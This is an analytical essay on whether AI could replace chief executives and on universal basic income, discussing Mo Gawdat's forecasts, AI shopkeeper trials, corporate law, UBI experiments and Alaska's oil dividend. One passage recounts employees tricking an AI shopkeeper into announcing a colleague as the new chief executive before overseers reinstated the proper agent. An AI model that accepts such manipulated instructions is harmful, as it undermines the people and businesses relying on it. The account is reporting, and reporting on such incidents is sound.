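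Memory has been a weakness in all these shops. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Anthropic gave its first AI shopkeeper a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit. An Andon Labs employee said Mona placed duplicate orders because earlier purchases had dropped out of the context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. Newer models and better tools have made AI shopkeepers harder to cheat and better at pricing, but have not reliably fixed the memory problem.

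The people who work for Luna have a mixed view of it. One clerk called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. But he sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, which it misidentifies as a loose coaster. He said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

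In the newest trial, Andon Labs had some of the strongest models available (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each invent and run five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account and no human help. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes one business that sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

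That ranking reflects the test's design more than the models' ability. Over three days, the surest way to limit losses is to spend little, and a model that did nothing would have beaten all three. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either. The trial shows that current models can set up a business without help, but finding customers for it takes longer than the test allowed.

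### Who may hold the office

The main objection to Gawdat's forecast is that a chief executive, besides making decisions, acts with the company's authority and answers for its failures. The board appoints a person to this role, and the law assumes that the person can be sued, dismissed or, in serious cases, imprisoned.

The law is clearest about directors, the board members who oversee a company. Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. It lets companies serve as the other directors, but an AI is neither a human nor a company. Parliament approved a near-total ban on companies serving as directors in 2015, but ministers had still not brought it into force ten years later.

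A chief executive is usually an officer, appointed by the board to run the business day to day. Delaware law requires directors, but not officers, to be natural persons, and it leaves officers' titles and duties largely to the company. Software still cannot hold the post, because it has no legal personality and so cannot owe the company a duty or sign a contract in its own name. Many chief executives also sit on the board, so the natural-person requirement applies to them too. In the United States, the chief executive of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

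The shop trials relied on people in the background to get around these limits. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on Luna's shop. Anthropic kept its shopkeeper away from payment systems so that a human had to approve purchases. When employees tricked the shopkeeper into announcing that a colleague named Mihir was the new chief executive, the project's overseers put Seymour Cash back in charge, much as a board would have done.

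Companies could do the same on a larger scale, with a human who keeps the title while AI makes the decisions. The law allows much of this, because directors may delegate work and take advice. But UK directors must still exercise independent judgement, and a Delaware board remains responsible for directing the company. In practice, a director who approves everything an AI suggests is unlikely to face a lawsuit until something goes badly wrong.

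A figurehead who was personally liable for an AI's choices would have good reason to demand a veto, and time to use it. If this became normal, AI would do much of the chief executive's work, as Gawdat predicts, but the post would remain. The competition argument would also be weaker, because a firm that waits for human approval loses some of the speed it gained from AI.

No large company appears to have given an AI a chief executive's full powers. The closest claim came from NetDragon, a Chinese games company, which in 2022 named an AI character called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Human executives continued to run the parent company. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want to hand their businesses over to Pion, the software that runs its own shops.

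### What executives expect, and managers' jobs

Several chief executives agree with Gawdat, at least in interviews. Sundar Pichai of Google said that a chief executive's work may be "one of the easier things" for AI to do one day, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that he would be ashamed if another big company had an AI chief executive before his own did. Abdullahi (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman* that he also discussed people's stubborn preference for a human face in the same conversation. Both men sell AI and risk little by saying that it could do even their own jobs.

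In a 2023 survey by the training company edX, nearly half of chief executives thought AI could replace most or all of their role. Royle (2023), in *Nearly half of CEOs believe that AI not only could—but should*, also quoted edX's head of business, who said chief executives "aren't going anywhere" and expected AI to free them from routine tasks and leave more time for leadership. The survey is poor evidence of what AI can do, because it measures what executives believed early in the AI boom.

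Job counts are a poor measure of whether AI is replacing chief executives, because a company that halves its staff still has one. If AI lets three people build what once took hundreds, as Gawdat says it did at his own company, there could be more companies and therefore more chief executives, each leading fewer people.

Middle managers are easier to count, and some large employers have cut them. Google told staff in August 2025 that it had 35 per cent fewer managers in charge of very small teams than a year earlier, although many of them had stayed on in other roles. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October and about 16,000 more in January 2026, partly to remove layers of management. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the October cuts were about culture and not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Companies choose most managers from experienced workers, whose employment has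 held steady in the ADP payroll records.

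## Universal basic income and the transition

Gawdat expects many people to depend on a UBI, but he distrusts it. In the August 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he argued that the people who paid for a UBI would soon want to cut it. He hoped that society would eventually need neither wages nor benefits.

### Why he expects the payments to shrink

Gawdat put consumption at 62 per cent of the US economy (the official share is closer to 68 per cent) and said such an economy works only if consumers can afford what it makes. If machines take their jobs, he argued, the state has to replace their wages by taxing those who make things with AI and robots. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) attributes the same point to Martin Ford, a futurist who has written about automation for years.

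Gawdat then considers UBI from the taxpayer's side. An owner who thinks in terms of labour arbitrage would see recipients as people who produce nothing and cost money, and would have reason to pay them "less and less", or nothing at all. Unlike workers, who can strike or move to a rival, people living on a UBI have nothing to withhold. He illustrates this with the 2013 film *Elysium*, in which the rich live in comfort on a space station (he remembered it as the moon) and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth.

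Owners' need for customers gives them little reason to keep funding a UBI. Suppose the state taxes owners $100 and gives it to people without jobs, who spend all of it on the owners' products. The owners get their $100 back but must make $100 worth of goods to earn it. Even if production cost nothing, they would only break even. One firm may gain if its rivals pay the tax and it makes the sales, but owners as a group do not. A UBI therefore depends on votes, law or conscience, as Gawdat fears.

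Votes alone can protect such a payment, though. Retired people don't produce anything for an employer either, and state pensions have survived for generations in most rich democracies because pensioners vote in large numbers. Pensioners can say that they paid in during their working lives, which someone who has never had a job could not. But even if recipients are idle and owners are selfish, Gawdat's argument holds only if the owners are also powerful enough to overrule an electorate in which most people receive the payment.

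Gawdat also thinks a UBI is hard to reconcile with Western ideology. He called it communism, then softened this to "at least socialism". Bartlett predicted unrest if unemployment in the United States reached 30 per cent. He said China would give its citizens a UBI if robots replaced every worker, and Gawdat agreed. China's record gives little support for this. Its main cash benefit for the poor is means-tested, and in 2021 Xi Jinping warned against "welfarism" that rewards laziness.

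Gawdat has also claimed that China has stopped firms from replacing workers with AI, which overstates what Chinese labour law does. In a case that the Beijing authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating his job. They reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own choice, so it did not count as a major change in circumstances that lets an employer end a contract. The ruling protects workers from some dismissals but does not stop companies from automating, moving staff to other work or hiring fewer people.

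Gawdat hopes for abundance in the long run. He says that once AI and robots make everything and energy is almost free, people could have whatever they asked for, within the planet's limits, much as hunter-gatherers picked berries. In 2025 he thought this possible in 10 to 12 years. According to Kemelova (2026), in *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI*, he later told reporters at a summit in Baku that the world could now create "the ultimate abundance", but that people who run existing institutions have little incentive to change them.

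Abundance would make a small UBI go much further, but people would still need it because robots cannot make everything cheap. Take someone who receives $1,000 a month and spends $600 of it on rent. If the price of everything except housing fell by 90 per cent, the remaining $400 would buy what $4,000 buys today. But robots cannot make more land in central London, and landlords who knew that tenants had money to spare could raise the rent.

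Gawdat also suggested, as a thought experiment, that if a UBI became too expensive, governments might put people in small rooms with a sedative and a virtual-reality headset, to live one imaginary life after another. He called this "the most humane way of handling UBI", provided nobody was forced into it, and said the less humane way was to start enough wars to reduce the number of recipients. A more practical alternative, which he called beautiful, was for everyone to keep their job but work ten hours a week, with AI doing 60 per cent of the work. Bartlett objected that countries and companies that refused to do this would outcompete those that agreed.

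### Furlough and a 98 per cent tax

For the nearer term, Gawdat's model is the furlough schemes through which governments paid idle workers' wages during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2023 he expected "furlough with AI within the next year", according to The Singju Post's transcript, but no major economy had introduced such a scheme by June 2024. He still favours furlough as a way to support people until they retrain.

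The comparison is weaker than it looks, because pandemic furlough kept people attached to jobs that governments expected to return. A call-centre worker replaced by AI has no job to return to. Supporting people until they retrain also assumes that there will be jobs to retrain for, which Gawdat mostly denies. If he is right, the retraining would never end and furlough would become a UBI for former workers.

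He wanted to pay for this by taxing AI. In the June 2023 interview he urged governments to "tax AI powered businesses at 98%", the rate others attribute to him, partly to slow them down and partly to support people who lost their jobs. He added that some of the money could go to people working on how to control AI. He did not hold firmly to 98 per cent, and later in the interview suggested that if a soap company pays 17 per cent, an AI company might pay "70, 80". He had made the same case for taxing AI, without a figure, in a speech the month before, published in *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness* (Gawdat, 2023).

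The tax's two aims, slowing AI down and funding support for displaced workers, conflict. If AI companies make $100 billion in profit, a 17 per cent tax raises $17 billion. If a 98 per cent tax drives nine tenths of that profit abroad or out of existence, it raises $9.8 billion. Slowing AI down may still be worth the lost revenue, but then the money for displaced workers has to come from somewhere else. A tax on profits would also raise nothing from a developer that was losing money.

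Bartlett objected that he would build his AI in Dubai to avoid the tax. "Yeah, you're right," Gawdat replied, and asked whether he had ever claimed to have an answer. But he argued that countries without such a tax would eventually run short of public money, because the gains would go to businesses. He also pointed out that a firm could avoid the tax by calling its software something other than AI.

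### What the military budget would buy

Gawdat's other proposed source of money is the world's military spending, which he put at $2.71 trillion for 2024. That matches the estimate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the standard source. Divided among 8.2 billion people, the spending comes to about $330 each a year, or $27 a month.

| | Total a year | Per head a year |
|---|---|---|
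| World military spending, shared among everyone on Earth | $2.7 trillion | $330 |
| US military spending, shared among US adults | $1 trillion | $3,700 |
| $1,000 a month for every US adult | $3.2 trillion | $12,000 |
| US federal revenue in 2025, per US adult | $5.2 trillion | $19,500 |

Abolishing the US armed forces would therefore pay for less than a third of a modest American UBI. The full payment would take about 61 per cent of federal revenue, before any spending on pensions, health care or debt interest. The net cost would be lower, because the state could tax the payment back from people who did not need it, and a UBI could replace some existing benefits. But a payment of $1,000 a month would be less than many retired Americans already receive from Social Security.

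The tax base is a bigger problem. More than four fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income tax and payroll taxes, and most of that is tax on wages. Mass unemployment would shrink this revenue just as more people needed support, though output might grow quickly at the same time. A $3.2 trillion programme would cost roughly a tenth of current US output, or about a twentieth if output doubled. The economy could afford that, but the government would have to collect much more of the money from profits and capital gains.

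Gawdat said that 10 to 12 per cent of arms money would end extreme poverty, less than 4 per cent would end hunger, and another 10 to 12 per cent would give everyone on the planet free health care. He did not say that it could fund a UBI for everyone. His figure for poverty is plausible. Twelve per cent of the total is about $325 billion, or $400 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, if the money reached exactly those people. His health figure is too low, since the same sum is only $40 a year for each person on Earth. It is closer to the extra $371 billion a year that World Health Organization researchers estimated in 2017 for a narrower goal, improving health care in 67 poorer countries.

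### What people do with the money

The largest American trial of regular cash payments began in 2020. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower, though a later revision put the gap nearer $2,000. With the payments included, they were still around $10,000 a year better off. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

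A German trial, whose results appeared in April 2025, found no such reduction. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the economic institute DIW Berlin compared them with 1,580 others. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week. Recipients saved more, were more satisfied with their lives and were more likely to change jobs or study.

The German and American results are compatible. If weekly hours typically differ by about ten from one person to another, the average for 122 people has a margin of error of nearly two hours, so a drop of 1.3 hours could easily go undetected. The German recipients also all lived alone, while many of the Americans had children and might have valued time at home more. Both trials are evidence against the idea that people stop working as soon as the state pays them, at least when the payment is temporary and too small to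 live on comfortably.

The American trial is also relevant to a contradiction in Gawdat's views. In August 2025 he mocked friends who said that displaced Americans would become entrepreneurs. "Please put yourself in the shoes of real people," he said, citing a truck driver replaced by an autonomous truck and a single mother with three jobs. In June 2026 he said that everyone can be "an entrepreneur in something". Cheaper AI tools might explain the change, since his own start-up relies on them. But they don't supply customers, and his original objection to the idea of new jobs was that customers would lack money. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear overall rise in the number who did.

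No trial has tested basic income under the conditions Gawdat predicts. Recipients in Texas could still find jobs, and their employers and landlords had no reason to change wages or rents because one person in thousands had an extra $1,000. Everyone knew when the money would stop. The same is true of city schemes such as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which paid residents $500 a month for 18 months, according to WBUR (2024).

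A trial in Kenya comes closer. The charity GiveDirectly has promised every adult in some villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. In early results, people moved from wage work into self-employment but did not work less overall. However, donors abroad pay for the trial. In an economy without jobs, the money would have to come from taxing the owners of the machines, and Gawdat worries about how they would react.

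### Alaska's dividend

Alaska offers a better test of whether payments reduce work. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, with no work requirement. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although part-time work increased.

For over three decades, a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount. Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state with a large budget deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. Residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete for money each year like any other programme. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore full payments, and fought the legislature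 over them for years. No dividend from 2016 to 2025 matched the old formula. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much.

This supports Gawdat's forecast more than his explanation. The dividend was cut because it competed with schools, roads and the police for state money, not because employers had no use for the recipients, most of whom had jobs. But Alaska has no state income tax, and legislators could have introduced one instead. Economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage found in 2016 that cutting the dividend would hurt poor households more than the other options. The cut was better for richer residents, who would have paid most of an income tax.

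The dividend has also lasted for more than 40 years, and in 2022, when oil prices were high, it reached a record $3,284. It rises and falls with oil prices and an annual budget fight, which is very different from Gawdat's quip that people would get a UBI and then, three weeks later, less of it. Such payments would still be a poor substitute for a wage, because a household with no other income could not absorb having them suddenly halved.

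### Other plans for the transition

Some politicians and AI executives share Gawdat's view that cash payments may be necessary. Jason Stockwood, the UK's investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country might need some form of UBI, along with lifelong retraining, to cushion industries that AI disrupts, though this was not government policy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would begin with incentive programmes and move to long-term income support only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he would pay for it with taxes on the relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

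Many economists would rather help people stay in work than pay everyone a basic income. Edmund Phelps, a Nobel laureate, has argued since the 1990s for subsidising the wages of low-paid workers, and Daron Acemoglu has called UBI a bad idea, partly because of its cost. Retraining has a mixed record, but in trials, American programmes that train people for a particular industry, with employers closely involved, have raised earnings by more than 10 per cent.

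These policies work best if Gawdat is wrong about new jobs. Suppose a machine can do a job for $12 an hour, so no employer will pay a person more than that. A subsidy of $6 lets the worker earn $18 and costs the state less than supporting them entirely. If the machine's cost falls to $1, the state has to pay $17 of the $18, and the scheme becomes a UBI that people must work to receive.

In an August 2026 essay, *The turbulent AI era is here*, Bill Gates suggested taxing AI to slow the rate at which firms replace people, according to Combs (2026), in *Bill Gates wants jobs reserved for humans amid AI boom*. He also wants governments to set aside some "Human Reserved" work, which Abraham, in *Bill Gates warns AI could permanently wipe out jobs*, presents as a way to avoid deep inequality and social upheaval. This turns Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" into a policy. Unlike a UBI, it would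 let people keep earning, so they could still withhold their work. But customers would pay for it through higher prices, which would give them good reason to look for a machine that did the reserved job more cheaply.

Elon Musk is far more optimistic. "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income," he told Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, as Fortune (2023) reported. Like Gawdat, he predicts abundance, and he has said that work will become optional within 20 years. Yet at a White House event in September 2026 he argued that AI would increase demand for human labour, according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk*. Both could be true if people chose to work in a rich economy, but only optional work would require the state to provide most people's income. Musk expects the government to pay for it, but that doesn't answer Gawdat's question about who would keep voting for the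 money.

Shared ownership is a more direct answer to that question. According to Knight, Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. He prefers public wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI companies, or "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power itself. People would then receive some of the profits as part-owners.

How well this protects them depends on who owns the shares. Alaska's fund belongs to the state, so politicians could cut the dividend without taking anything residents owned. Shares in each citizen's name would be harder to take away, but people who needed cash could sell them, and within a generation a few people might own the machines again. A rule against selling would prevent that, but only as long as the legislature kept it.
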